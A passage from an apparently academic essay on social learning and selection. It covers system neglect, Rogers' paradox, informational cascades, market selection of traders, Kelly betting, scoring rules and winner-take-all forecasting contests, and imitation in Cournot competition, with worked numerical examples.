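Innocenti and Rozzi acknowledge that their agents never think about q. They defend this as an extreme form of system neglect, a common human error in which people pay close attention to signals and too little to the process that produces them.

The term comes from *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005), which reports three experiments with coloured balls. A computer first drew from an urn with mostly red balls and could switch at any point to one with mostly blue balls. Participants knew the chance of a switch and the mix of colours in each urn. In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of each ball before seeing it. When switches were rare and the urns were similar, they first predicted blue when the true chance that a switch had happened was only about 11% on average. When switches were common and the urns were very different, they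 waited until it was about 90%.

Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen, in *Demand forecasting behavior*, found the same pattern when people forecast sales. Innocenti and Rozzi point out that these forecasters, like their own agents, did not know the parameters of the process. Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023), in *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*, repeated two of the original conditions at universities in Texas and Michigan. The key measure is the share of the latest forecast error that people add to their next forecast.

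| Condition | Ideal weight | Original study | Texas | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The underlying level of sales never changes | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| The underlying level changes a lot | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

These results only partly support the defence. The weights rise from one condition to the other by a third to a half of the ideal amount, whereas they would stay the same if people neglected the process completely. Massey and Wu's participants also responded somewhat to the process, though they were much closer to complete neglect than to Bayes' rule. Massey and Wu describe models with no such response as too extreme. In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu (2026) repeated the task with people in a brain scanner and again found partial neglect.

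The direction of the error also matters. When the process is stable, people keep overreacting to the latest surprise. In the basic model q never changes, but a standard agent hardly reacts to anything after 100 signals. This looks more like how people behave in unstable environments, where they react too little. That comparison is reasonable if the relevant fact is the firm's current performance, which changes often, but not if it is q.

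Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*, tested whether experience reduces system neglect. They gave 240 students 20 rounds each with a single pair of urns and a fixed chance of switching, and told them after each round what had happened. System neglect fell only modestly, and in the last four rounds, 40 of 48 comparisons between conditions still went in the direction it predicts. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, studied a different error, the neglect of base rates. They found that mistakes last longer when people have a wrong picture of the problem, because they are confident in their first answers and pay less attention to feedback. In a 2020 draft of the same study, they reported that learning was slow and incomplete even after 200 rounds.

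Evidence also supports the model's other assumption, that most agents misjudge how reliable their signals are. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets.

So it is plausible that many investors would never estimate q. But a model of selection has to include unusual agents, because selection can make a rare type common. In Massey and Wu's second experiment, 29 of 32 participants mostly showed the predicted pattern. The other three may just have been lucky or careless. But if even a few investors track the process properly, the interesting question is whether they would outlast conformists, and we can't answer it from the typical person's mistakes.

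### Newcomers of random type

Innocenti and Rozzi also conclude that different ways of reading evidence coexist in the long run, and compare this with experiments in which some people follow the majority and others don't. The random replacement in their model makes coexistence close to automatic, since even a type whose members all left at the first opportunity would still make up part of the population.

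Innocenti and Rozzi write that better heuristics "proliferate", but accurate agents in this model just stay longer. If newcomers are equally likely to be of any type, the long-run shares reveal how much longer. Each type gains the same number of members at each turnover, so once the shares have settled, each must also lose the same number. A type with a lower exit rate therefore needs more members to produce the same number of exits:

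conformists' exit rate ÷ standard agents' exit rate = standard agents' share ÷ conformists' share

When q is 50%, this ratio is 15.3 ÷ 40.0, or about 0.38, so conformists exit at 38% of the standard agents' rate and stay about 2.6 times as long. When q is 90%, the ratio is 0.50. These are large differences in survival, and if success were heritable, they could have larger effects than the shares in the table reflect.

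Innocenti and Rozzi do not model inheritance, so its effects can only be inferred. Suppose each newcomer took the type of a randomly chosen survivor, as when new investors imitate the methods of firms still in business. Suppose also that 20% of conformists and 52% of standard agents exited at each turnover, which fits the ratio of 0.38. Then 80% of conformists and 48% of standard agents would survive, so the number of conformists per standard agent would grow by two thirds each time. Starting from equal numbers, conformists would outnumber standard agents by about 165 to one after ten turnovers.

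The exit rates would not stay the same for that long, because they come from a population in which all five types contribute to the anchor. As conformists took over, they would increasingly rely on one another. Innocenti and Rozzi say that the anchor is useful only while the population stays varied, and they see the same tension in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*. The exit rule is also relative, so the least accurate agents would have to leave even if only conformists remained. Inheritance might therefore give conformists nearly the whole population, or it might weaken the anchor enough for another type to recover. Inheritance would also let a small group of agents who estimated q multiply, whereas random replacement would only let them stay longer.

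## Whether the crowd stays informative when many follow it

Innocenti and Rozzi warn that the anchor in their model helps conformists only while the population stays varied. The warning applies to conformity in general, because a learner who only follows others adds nothing to what the group knows. If selection favours followers, fewer members are left to gather information for the rest.

### Rogers' paradox

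Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, worked out where this process ends for an imaginary animal called the snerdwump. Some snerdwumps learn for themselves. They always find the right behaviour, which is worth 1, but the search costs them 0.2, so they end up with 0.8. The others copy a random member of the previous generation, which costs nothing. Each generation there is a 10% chance that the environment changes and all earlier behaviour stops working. (These are the simplified payoffs of *Model 18*, a companion to the tutorial *Model 19*.)

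Every copied behaviour goes back to some snerdwump who learned it first-hand. If a share p of the population copies, the chance that this happened exactly n generations ago is p^(n−1) × (1 − p), and the chance that the behaviour still works is 0.9^n. Adding up over all n gives

copier's average payoff = 0.9(1 − p) ÷ (1 − 0.9p)

| Share who copy | Copier's payoff | Individual learner's payoff | Population average |
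|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One third | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 56% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

A lone copier does better than the learners, so copying spreads. It stops spreading when 56% of the population copies, where both types get a payoff of 0.8. The average payoff is then the same as if nobody copied, a result known as Rogers' paradox. The population would do best with about a third of its members copying, but selection pushes copying past that point because each additional copier still gains.

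If the chance of environmental change falls to 1%, copiers rise to 96% of the population, but the average is still 0.8. The average is also 0.8 if copiers follow the majority instead of copying at random. Individual learners get 0.8 whatever the others do, so in any stable mixture the copiers must also get 0.8.

Culture has plainly helped people settle most of the planet, so Rogers concluded that the model must leave out something important, not that human culture is useless. Rogers suggested four candidates: snerdwumps don't prefer to copy successful individuals, don't favour useful behaviours, don't improve on what they copy, and don't choose how to learn according to the information available.

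### Copying first and checking afterwards

*Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) models a "critical learner", who copies first and learns individually only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory.

With the numbers above, a population of critical learners always acquires the right behaviour and loses the 0.2 only in the one generation in ten when the environment has changed, so its average payoff is 0.98. A pure copier among them would get 0.9 and a pure individual learner 0.8, so neither can spread. Enquist and colleagues find that critical learning always beats pure copying. It also resists invasion by other strategies unless copying is very inaccurate or itself lowers the payoff much more than individual learning does, or the environment is highly variable.

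This solution assumes that learners can check whether a copied behaviour works without losing any fitness. That is reasonable for a way of cracking nuts, but much less so for a habit that causes skin cancer decades later. If checking lowers fitness by 0.1 each generation, a population of only critical learners has a fitness of 0.88. A pure copier among them gets 0.9, so copying spreads again until about 22% of the population copies without checking, and average fitness falls slightly, to 0.875. If checking lowers fitness by 0.16, the average falls back to 0.8. The free-rider problem therefore returns, because copiers benefit from other learners' checking and too few learners check.

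Other changes to the model can also let copying raise average success. *Rogers' paradox recast and resolved* places the learners in a spatial simulation and finds that even pure copying does so in some circumstances. Eriksson, Miu and colleagues (2024), in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, ran a computer tournament between programs that decided when to learn something new and when to improve what they already knew. Improved behaviours became more rewarding as individuals converged on a few successful ones. Copied information gets steadily worse in Rogers' model, but in this tournament a crowd that concentrated on a few behaviours could keep improving them.

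### How perfect Bayesians follow a mistaken crowd

Rogers' copiers have no evidence of their own. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that people who do have their own evidence can be perfectly rational and still ignore it. Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year.

Suppose one of two restaurants, A and B, is better, with equal odds for each. People arrive one at a time, each with a private tip that is right 70% of the time. They see which restaurant each earlier arrival chose, but not the tip that person had. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

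The first person follows their tip. The second person goes to the same restaurant if their tip agrees, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. Suppose both go to A. The first choice multiplies the odds in favour of A by 7/3. The second choice is weaker evidence because it may have been a coin toss. The second person would follow the first to A 85% of the time if A is better and 65% of the time if B is better, so their choice multiplies the odds by only 1.31. Together the two choices make the odds about three to one in favour of A.

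A third person with a tip for B divides those odds by 7/3. That leaves odds of about 1.3 to one in favour of A, so they go to A anyway. The fourth person knows that the third would have gone to A with either tip, so they learn nothing from that choice and face the same three-to-one odds. The same is true of everyone after them, so they all go to A, which is called an informational cascade.

If the first two people choose differently, their tips must have pointed in opposite directions. The tips cancel out, and the third person is in the same position as the first.

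When A is better, the first two people both go to A with probability 59.5%, both go to B with probability 19.5%, and split with probability 21%. Each split starts the process again, so the chance that the crowd settles on the wrong restaurant is

19.5 ÷ (19.5 + 59.5) = about 25%

By the time the fifth person arrives, a cascade has begun in 96% of cases. Even in an endless queue, perfect Bayesians are therefore right only 75% of the time, which is only slightly better than one person using their own tip. Twenty-five people who pooled their tips and went with the majority would be right 98% of the time.

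Nobody in the queue has a conformist bias, but an observer would see only conformity. The Bayesians differ from simple majority-followers in how confident they are. Someone who treated 20 identical choices as 20 independent tips would put the odds that the crowd is right at about 23 million to one. The Bayesians know the odds are only three to one. If a newspaper published a single tip for B, of the usual 70% quality, the odds would fall to 1.3 to one, and the next person with a private tip for B would choose B. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this fragility to explain why mass behaviour can change suddenly.

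Someone who ignored the queue and followed their own tip would be right 70% of the time instead of 75%, but would give everyone behind them new evidence. If every tenth person did this, and everyone knew which ones they were, the thousandth person could draw on about 100 independent tips and would almost never be wrong. But selection for individual success would disfavour people who followed their own tips, as it disfavours individual learners among the snerdwumps.

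How badly a crowd does depends on how much its choices reveal about people's private evidence. *Adaptive social learning* (March, 2011) points out that if people can choose from a continuous range of actions, and do better the closer they come to the best one, each action reveals the private evidence behind it. In the restaurant example, people could announce their probabilities instead of picking a restaurant. Strong private evidence also helps. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (Kartik, Lee and colleagues, 2022) explains that with two possible states of the world, a sequence of Bayesians is sure to reach the truth eventually only if a single private signal can be arbitrarily convincing. With more than two states, it can be enough that someone will eventually get a signal strong enough to rule out the current wrong choice. In one of the paper's simulations, people switched back and forth between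 two wrong actions before settling on the right one.

This may take a long time, though. March notes that the more people learn from earlier choices, the less their own choices reveal, so learning from others slows down.

Experiments suggest that people are less prone to this than perfect Bayesians, because they follow their private evidence more often. March suggests that doing so isn't simply a mistake. People have to estimate from limited experience how informative others' choices are. When these estimates are noisy, a Bayesian calculation based on them gives private evidence too little weight on average, so people who give it extra weight tend to earn more. As a side effect, others can learn more from their choices.

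### Betting the market price

A trader can follow the crowd by using current prices as their probabilities. In the simple market with one security per outcome, where traders save equal fractions of their wealth, each round multiplies a trader's share of the market's wealth by the probability they gave the outcome that occurred, divided by that outcome's price. If A costs 0.6 and B costs 0.4, a price-follower puts 60% of their investment on A and 40% on B. Their probability for each outcome equals its price, so their share stays the same whichever occurs. The price-follower therefore survives beside a trader who knows the true probabilities, without knowing anything about A or B beyond their prices.

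The follower also has no effect on the price. If followers hold a share f of all wealth, then

price = f × price + sum over other traders of (share of wealth × belief)

Solving this for the price gives the average belief of the other traders, weighted by their wealth.

Because market prices update like a Bayesian's beliefs, a trader who follows the price makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian who treats every other trader's method as a hypothesis, with a prior equal to that trader's starting share of the non-followers' wealth. The follower gets these forecasts from the price without doing the Bayesian calculation.

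If 100 other traders start equally rich, the best of them can become at most 100 times as rich, by winning everything the other 99 had. So the follower falls behind the best trader by a factor of at most 100, which is also the most that a Bayesian with 100 equally likely hypotheses can fall behind the best hypothesis.

The argument holds beyond this simple market. In *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, Pietro Dindo and Filippo Massari prove that, for a wide range of preferences, no trader can be more accurate in the long run than the market's consensus forecast. Traders survive only if they match its accuracy. The proof assumes that the market is complete, traders are equally patient and total output is bounded.

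### If everyone follows the price

Followers don't influence the price in this model. Whether they hold 1% of the wealth or 99%, the remaining traders compete with one another in the same way, and the price takes the same path. But if followers hold all the wealth, the equation above becomes "price = price", which any number satisfies, so the price no longer carries information. Dindo and Massari exclude this case because it has no definite equilibrium.

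When information costs money, the problem starts much earlier. Suppose one group of traders pays 0.1% of its wealth each round for research that reveals the true probability, and everyone else follows the price. The researchers' belief sets the price, so the price is right. But the followers can then trade on the same information without paying for it, so the researchers have no advantage to offset their costs. After 10,000 rounds, the researchers' wealth relative to the followers' has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000, and it continues to fall towards zero.

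Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made the general argument in 1980. If prices already reflected all useful information, nobody could profit from costly research, so nobody would do it, and prices would then reflect none of that information. They concluded that prices must stay inaccurate enough for researchers to earn back their costs. In the example, if the true probability is 70%, research that costs 0.1% a round pays for itself only when the price is wrong by at least about two percentage points. Something has to maintain that error, such as the traders with random beliefs in Mailath and Sandroni's model.

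This is close to Rogers' paradox, with researchers as the individual learners and price-followers as the copiers. In both cases, the two types can coexist over time only if they do equally well.

### Leaning on the price without giving up your own view

Between following the price completely and ignoring it, a trader can bet on

(1 − α) × price + α × own belief

where α is the weight on the trader's own belief. Dindo and Massari study traders who do this without asking where the price came from. They want to reconcile two explanations of why prices are accurate. If prices are accurate because individual errors cancel out, the market needs traders with different errors. But selection moves all the wealth to the most accurate trader, which removes this diversity.

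In the main example, A has a true chance of 50%, and two traders believe it is 40% and 70%. If both ignore the price, the second trader's share of the wealth shrinks towards zero and the price settles at 40%. If both give their own belief a weight of 0.2, both survive, because wealth keeps flowing back to whichever of them has fallen behind. Wealth flowed the same way between the traders who bet halfway between their own belief and the price.

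The price then fluctuates around the level at which their forecasts are equally accurate. The table gives this level for three values of α. It also gives rough estimates of how far the price typically is from that level and how long the market takes to correct half of a large error.

| Weight on own belief, α | The two forecasts at that level | Price level | Typical distance from it | Rounds to halve an error |
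|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 47% and 53% | 48.75% | 5 points | about 50 |
| 0.05 | 49.25% and 50.75% | 49.7% | 2 points | about 180 |
| 0.001 | 49.985% and 50.015% | 49.995% | 0.3 points | about 8,000 |

The less traders trust their own beliefs, the more accurate the price becomes in the long run. Dindo and Massari prove that the price approaches the true probability as α approaches zero, provided that this probability is a mixture of the beliefs of the traders who rely on the price. They describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the traders' trust in the price makes it accurate.

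The last column of the table shows a serious limitation. When α is tiny, the two traders make nearly identical bets, so little wealth changes hands and an initial error can last for thousands of rounds. If the true probability changed every few hundred rounds, traders with α = 0.2 would probably produce a more accurate price than traders with a tiny α. The theorem assumes a world that never changes, which is also where Rogers' copiers do best.

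Relying on the market price is fairly safe for an individual trader. Dindo and Massari prove that it never lowers a trader's average accuracy over the long run, and usually raises it. Even a trader whose own belief is exactly right loses no long-run average accuracy, because that trader comes to dominate the market and the price converges to their belief.

These results apply to traders who follow the market's consensus forecast, which equals the price only in special cases, such as when everyone has logarithmic utility and total output is constant. When traders are less risk-averse than logarithmic utility implies, the price is no more accurate than the consensus, and Dindo and Massari leave open whether the crowd is still more accurate than its best member.

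### A Bayesian crowd made of simple copiers

A crowd can also behave like a Bayesian learner without prices or bets. *Bayesian collective learning emerges from heuristic social learning* (Krafft, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-step rule called social sampling. Each person picks an option to consider, with probability proportional to its current popularity, and then looks at its most recent result. They accept the option with probability η if the result was good and 1 − η if it was bad, where η is the success rate of the best option. If they reject it, they start again.

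Suppose three options have popularities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and η is 0.6. Today the second option did well and the others did badly. The chances of considering and accepting each one are 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Dividing each by their sum gives tomorrow's popularities of 43%, 39% and 17%.

Krafft and colleagues prove that if one option succeeds with probability η and all the others succeed half the time, the popularity of each option in an infinite population equals the Bayesian probability that it is the best, given every result so far. The population updates by Bayes' rule, with each option's current popularity as its prior. Each individual remembers at most one recent result, but the options' popularity reflects all the earlier ones.

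The first step has to be random copying. *Human collective intelligence as distributed Bayesian inference* (2016), an earlier version of the work, reports that groups do much better when people use popularity in exact proportion than when they depart from this even slightly. The formula for conformity that raises popularity to a power f shows why. Each round, the group multiplies its old log odds by f before adding the new evidence. With f = 1.1, a result from 10 rounds ago counts 2.6 times as much as the latest one, and a result from 50 rounds ago counts 117 times as much, so early luck decides the outcome. With f = 0.9, people slightly favour unpopular options, and old evidence loses half its weight in about seven rounds, which could be useful if the best option sometimes changes.

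People who skip the second step do less damage. If 80% of the population copies at random without checking, they reproduce yesterday's popularities, and only the other 20% move towards the Bayesian answer. An option's new popularity is then 0.8 × old popularity + 0.2 × Bayesian probability. This is Massari's under-reaction rule with α = 0.2, so the group learns more slowly but stops learning only if everybody skips the check. If checking takes effort, though, selection will again favour those who skip it.

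Krafft and colleagues tested the model on a year of data from 57,455 users of eToro, a trading website where people can automatically copy another user's trades. Popular traders gained many followers after a good day and lost many after a bad one, while unpopular traders gained few even when they did well. A regression that let popularity and performance reinforce each other explained 37% of the variation in new followers, compared with 27% for one that treated them separately.

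Evidence that the crowd's choices matched a Bayesian's probabilities is much weaker. The correlation between the two was 0.03 across all traders and 0.17 among traders with at least one follower. Taking logarithms, which reduces the influence of extreme values, raised these figures to 0.06 and 0.43. The users also learned more slowly than was optimal. Krafft and colleagues acknowledge that they have only aggregate evidence, so they can't tell what rule any individual used. They also acknowledge that the website encouraged users to pay attention to popularity by letting them sort traders by it. The study shows that a crowd of this kind can be roughly Bayesian, but it doesn't show that crowds usually are.

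### Rivals, or one rule at two levels

How a conformist counts other people's opinions partly determines whether it competes with a Bayesian or is effectively one. Suppose 100 traders start equally rich. One correctly believes that A has a 70% chance, and the other 99 believe it has a 50% chance. Two newcomers with a little money join them. One bets according to the market price, and the other bets according to the traders' average opinion, counting each trader once. In the first round, both forecast a 50.2% chance of A.

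After 200 rounds, 140 of which came up A, the accurate trader holds nearly all the money apart from the newcomers', and the price is almost exactly 70%. The average opinion is still 50.2%. If the newcomers began with equal wealth, the one who follows the price is now about 100,000 times as rich as the one who follows the average opinion. Both conformed to a crowd, but the price weights opinions by past accuracy, unlike the average, which is a headcount. The anchor in Innocenti and Rozzi's model is also a headcount, although the exit of inaccurate agents partly filters it in the same way.

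So a group can update as a Bayesian would even when its members simply follow others. This requires the group to weight opinions or options by how well they have done, and some members to keep adding evidence. Majority copying breaks the first condition by giving popular options more weight than their record justifies, and a cascade breaks the second even though everyone in it is a Bayesian.

When the effort of gathering evidence outweighs the benefit to the person who gathers it, selection favours followers over researchers, even if the followers depend on the research. The conflict is then between those who gather evidence and those who don't, and a Bayesian can be in either group.

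A group can be accurate without rewarding its accurate members. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) finds that, in a model with a continuum of traders, markets can favour lucky traders with wrong beliefs over skilled traders with accurate ones, while prices remain efficient.

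## What selection rewards: growth, accuracy, rank or agreement

A market rewards traders whose wealth grows fastest. Innocenti and Rozzi's model removes agents with large squared errors, and models of cultural evolution mostly reward people for choosing the right behaviour, however unsure they were. These measures can rank the same learners in opposite orders, so studies disagree about which learners win partly because they define success differently.

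### Growth and the Kelly rule

Blume gives the example of a gambler who can take the same bet 50 times, each time with a two-thirds chance of doubling the stake and a one-third chance of losing it. Staking everything every time maximises expected wealth, which grows by a third each round and reaches 1.77 million times the starting amount. But the gambler ends up with nothing unless all 50 bets win, which has a chance of about one in 640 million.

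A gambler who stakes a fixed fraction f each time can't go broke this way. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so if two thirds of the bets win, log wealth grows each round by an average of

(2/3) × log(1 + f) + (1/3) × log(1 − f)

This is highest when f is one third.

| Fraction staked | Expected wealth after 50 rounds, as a multiple of starting wealth | Multiple if two thirds of the bets win |
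|---|---|---|
| One third | 194 | 17 |
| Two thirds | about 23,000 | 0.28 |
| Everything | 1.77 million | 0 |

The Kelly rule is to choose the bet with the highest expected growth in log wealth. Here, staking one third of one's wealth has the same effect as betting two thirds on winning and one third on losing, because equal bets on the two sides cancel out. The Kelly gambler therefore divides their wealth in proportion to the true probabilities.

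When wealth compounds, the fittest policy is to bet in proportion to one's true beliefs, known as the Kelly rule. In a market with one security per outcome, a trader who puts a fraction a of their investment on the outcome that happens multiplies that investment by a ÷ price. The average of log(a ÷ price) is highest when the fractions equal the true probabilities, whatever the prices are, so a trader who wants the fastest growth should bet what they believe. Blume adds that a trader who starts with the same wealth but uses any other rule has at most a 1/M chance of being M times as rich as the Kelly trader on any given date.

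Blume also proves that a wrong belief never reduces growth per round by more than its relative entropy. The reduction can be much smaller. If betting on a loss isn't possible, someone who thinks the gamble above has a 20% chance of winning will not bet. They give up 0.057 of growth per round, although the relative entropy of their belief is 0.511. Someone who puts the chance at 45% doesn't bet either and does equally well, so selection by growth can't distinguish between beliefs that lead to the same bets.

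The Kelly rule depends on wealth being multiplied from one round to the next. If the gambler instead received a fresh $1 every round and put the proceeds aside, staking the whole dollar would be best. Over 50 rounds it would bring in about $67 on average, compared with $56 from staking a third.

### Reckless traders as a group

*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) argues that traders who misjudge risk can come to dominate a market. Noise traders are people who trade on worthless information or mistaken beliefs. In the paper's model, they underestimate how much returns vary, so they take more risk and earn higher expected returns. The paper argues that they survive as a group, even though bad luck ruins many of them individually.

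Blume and Easley reply with a simpler model in which each trader bets on a separate coin. The gamble from the last example shows how the dispute arises. Informed traders know they have a two-thirds chance of winning and stake one third of their wealth. Over-confident traders think they have a five-sixths chance, so under the Kelly rule they stake two thirds.

An over-confident trader's expected wealth grows by 22% a round, compared with 11% for an informed trader. If both groups are large enough for luck to average out, the over-confident group's wealth grows by 10% a round relative to the informed group's. But with ordinary luck, an over-confident trader loses about 2.5% a round, while an informed trader gains 5.8%.

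De Long and colleagues in effect let the number of traders go to infinity before looking at the long run. Blume and Easley argue that this is the wrong order, because real economies have a finite number of traders. With any fixed number of traders, each over-confident trader's wealth eventually becomes negligible relative to any informed trader's, so the combined wealth of the over-confident traders does too.

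Blume and Easley are right about the long run, but the over-confident group may stay ahead for hundreds of rounds first. Its lead comes from a few very lucky members, and it lasts longer in larger groups because their luckiest members are luckier. By a rough calculation, the over-confident group typically stays ahead for about 250 rounds with 1,000 traders in each group, and for about 600 with a million in each.

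The result would change if a large group of over-confident traders pooled their winnings after every round and divided them equally. Each member's wealth would then grow by about 22% a round. Informed traders who shared could do even better by staking everything, so the advantage comes from betting more, not from the mistaken belief. Sharing wouldn't help traders who all bet on the same coin, because they would all lose at the same time.

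Blume and Easley think the simplest argument for the survival of noise traders is that incomplete markets may leave informed traders with no way to bet against them.

### Squared error and right answers

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster's expected score is highest only when they report their true belief. Infinitely many rules have this property, as Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. One is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which determines wealth in the market models. Another is squared error, (y − x)², where y is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the average squared error is

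q(1 − q) + (y − q)²

The squared-error and logarithmic rules both rank a perfectly accurate forecaster first, but they can disagree about who comes second. Suppose an event has a 1% chance, and one forecaster says 0.01% while another says 5%. The first does better on squared error because 0.01% is closer to 1%. The second does better on the logarithmic rule, losing an average of 0.025 per round relative to a perfectly accurate forecaster, while the first loses 0.036. If they start with equal wealth and bet according to their forecasts for 1,000 rounds, and the event happens ten times, the second ends up about 95,000 times as rich as the first.

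*Scoring Rules*, a chapter from an online guide to forecasting, points out that the logarithmic rule is more sensitive at small probabilities. A trader who bets everything against a rare disaster loses all their wealth the first time it happens. Under squared error, the same forecast loses one point in that round and none in the others. Selection by squared error therefore penalises people much less for dismissing rare events.

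Many tasks give credit only for a right answer. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and each learner either bets on it or guesses whether it will happen.

| Forecast | Guesses that are right | Extra squared error | Growth lost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 70% | 0.036 | 0.074 |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 70% | 0.084 | 0.778 |

All three learners make the same guess, so selecting for right answers favours none of them. But in a market, if the event happened in 14 rounds out of 20, the trader who bet 70% would end up nearly six million times as rich as the one who bet 99%.

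Rewarding right answers suits learners who pick an option without estimating probabilities, such as people who copy the majority. It also helped the simple smoothers in Klumpp's simulations, which nearly always made the same guess as the Bayesian. But it lets over-confidence and under-confidence persist as long as they don't change the guess.

### Rewarding only the top forecaster

Many contests reward only the people at the top of the ranking. Netflix offered $1 million to the team that best predicted how users would rate films. The Good Judgment Project, a tournament for forecasting world events, gave the top 2% of its forecasters the title of "superforecaster".

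Contests like these encourage exaggeration even when they use a proper scoring rule. If an event has a 70% chance, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 100%, the exaggerator has the smaller squared error whenever the event happens, and so wins 70% of the time. If both make the same forecasts for ten such events, the exaggerator wins only if at least nine happen, which has a chance of about 15%. Over 100 events, the exaggerator's chance of winning is less than one in 5,000.

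Adding more events doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate, though. A forecaster who says 70% for nine of the ten events and exaggerates only on the last still beats the honest forecaster 70% of the time.

Exaggerating can also improve a forecaster's chance of winning when forecasters disagree. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance and another thinks it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks is 20% likely. By reporting more than 90%, the first would instead win if the event happens, which that forecaster thinks is 80% likely.

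In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) found that forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival should typically push their reported probabilities towards zero or one. Andrew Landgraf similarly took his rivals into account when he won a 2017 competition to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. He modelled both the games and what the other competitors were likely to submit, then looked for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

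A forecaster who reports the true probability of an event can have no chance of winning a forecasting competition. In a 2018 version of their paper, Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which one forecaster reports the true probability, another says 100%, and a third says 0%. Whether or not the event happens, one of the last two gets a perfect score.

Selection can favour exaggeration even when nobody exaggerates on purpose, but this depends heavily on how many forecasters survive each round. In a hypothetical large pool, half the forecasters say 70% for every event and the other half say 100%. Each faces a different set of ten events, all with a true chance of 70%. If only the best 1% survive, every survivor is an exaggerator, because 2.8% of the exaggerators see all ten events happen and so have no error. If the best half survive, 62% of the survivors are honest.

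Exaggerated forecasts can sometimes help the people who use them. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result that, in one standard model, the average of forecasts from a winner-take-all contest is more accurate than the average of honest ones. An average of honest forecasts is often too cautious. If three people each have an independent tip that is right 70% of the time, and all three tips agree, the average of their honest forecasts is 70%, although the tips together justify about 93%. Witkowski and colleagues point out that better ways of combining forecasts already correct for this excess caution using honest reports.

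They also prove that no contest without an element of chance can always make honesty strictly the best policy. Their remedy is a lottery. If each score is one minus the squared error, and there are n forecasters, each wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

*Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) proposes paying each forecaster the difference between their own score and the average of the others' scores. Forecasters can't change the others' scores, so each does best by maximising their own expected score, which they do by reporting honestly. Comparing forecasters with one another therefore doesn't have to distort their reports. The distortion comes from giving the whole reward to the highest scorer, however small their lead.

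In the contest between the forecasts of 70% and 100%, the lottery raises the honest forecaster's chance of winning on one event from 30% to 54.5%. With many independent events, the organiser can run one lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The honest forecaster then wins the prize about 82% of the time over 100 events and 99.8% over 1,000. Adding up the scores would pick the honest forecaster more reliably over 100 events, but would give both forecasters a reason to exaggerate.

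### When agreement pays

In the cases so far, the right answer hasn't depended on what other learners choose, but sometimes it does. For example, the safest side of the road for a driver is the side everyone else uses. In situations like this, conformity can be the best policy even if the crowd has no useful information about which option is better in itself.

Suppose people meet in random pairs and choose between two standards. Each gets 1 point if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and none if they choose differently. If 40% of the population uses B, choosing A yields an average of 0.6 points and choosing B yields 0.8. A learner who expects these shares to stay the same should choose B, and so should one who copies whichever choice yields the most points, but one who copies the majority chooses A.

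If most people copy the majority, though, their copying soon makes A the better choice. When each person looks at three others and follows the majority, the share using B falls from 40% to 35.2% in one round and 28.4% in the next. Once it drops below a third, A gives more than B. A Bayesian who saw this coming would switch to A too, and everyone would end up with 1 instead of 2.

Selection may not favour either rule in games of this kind. Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang's *Evolving Rules* (2025) describes a 2002 model by Juang in which some people copy the action with the highest average payoff and others work out the best reply to what people did last time. People sometimes switch rules, picking at random from those in use. In the long run everyone settles on the better standard, but either rule can be the only one left.

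A mixture of rules can also lead to an outcome that no single rule would produce. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* (Golman, 2010) analyses a coordination game with five actions. One is terrible, and another looks attractive at first because it does well against people who choose the terrible one. The other three are conventions that a population can settle on. From almost any starting point, people who copy only the action with the highest payoff settle on one convention. People who are more likely to copy an action the higher its payoff settle on another. If everyone sometimes uses each rule, the population settles on the third, even if they use one of the rules very rarely.

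### Beating a rival without getting richer

When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each firm's output lowers the price for all of them. Economists call this Cournot competition, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who analysed it in 1838. Suppose two firms each have costs of 10 per unit, and the price is 100 minus their total output. If each firm chooses the output that maximises its own profit given the other's output, both settle on 30 units and make a profit of 900.

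Now suppose both firms copy whichever earned more in the last round. If one accidentally raises its output from 30 to 35, its profit falls to 875. But the extra output also lowers the price for the other firm, whose profit falls to 750. The second firm therefore copies the first. More such accidents push output up until both firms produce 45, the price equals the cost of production, and neither makes any profit. Neither firm can then get ahead of the other by changing its output. Fernando Vega-Redondo proved in 1997 that imitation leads to this outcome in the long run if firms make occasional mistakes.

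An imitator does much better against an optimiser, a firm that chooses the most profitable output given what the other firm last produced. If the imitator produces 45, the optimiser then produces 22.5.

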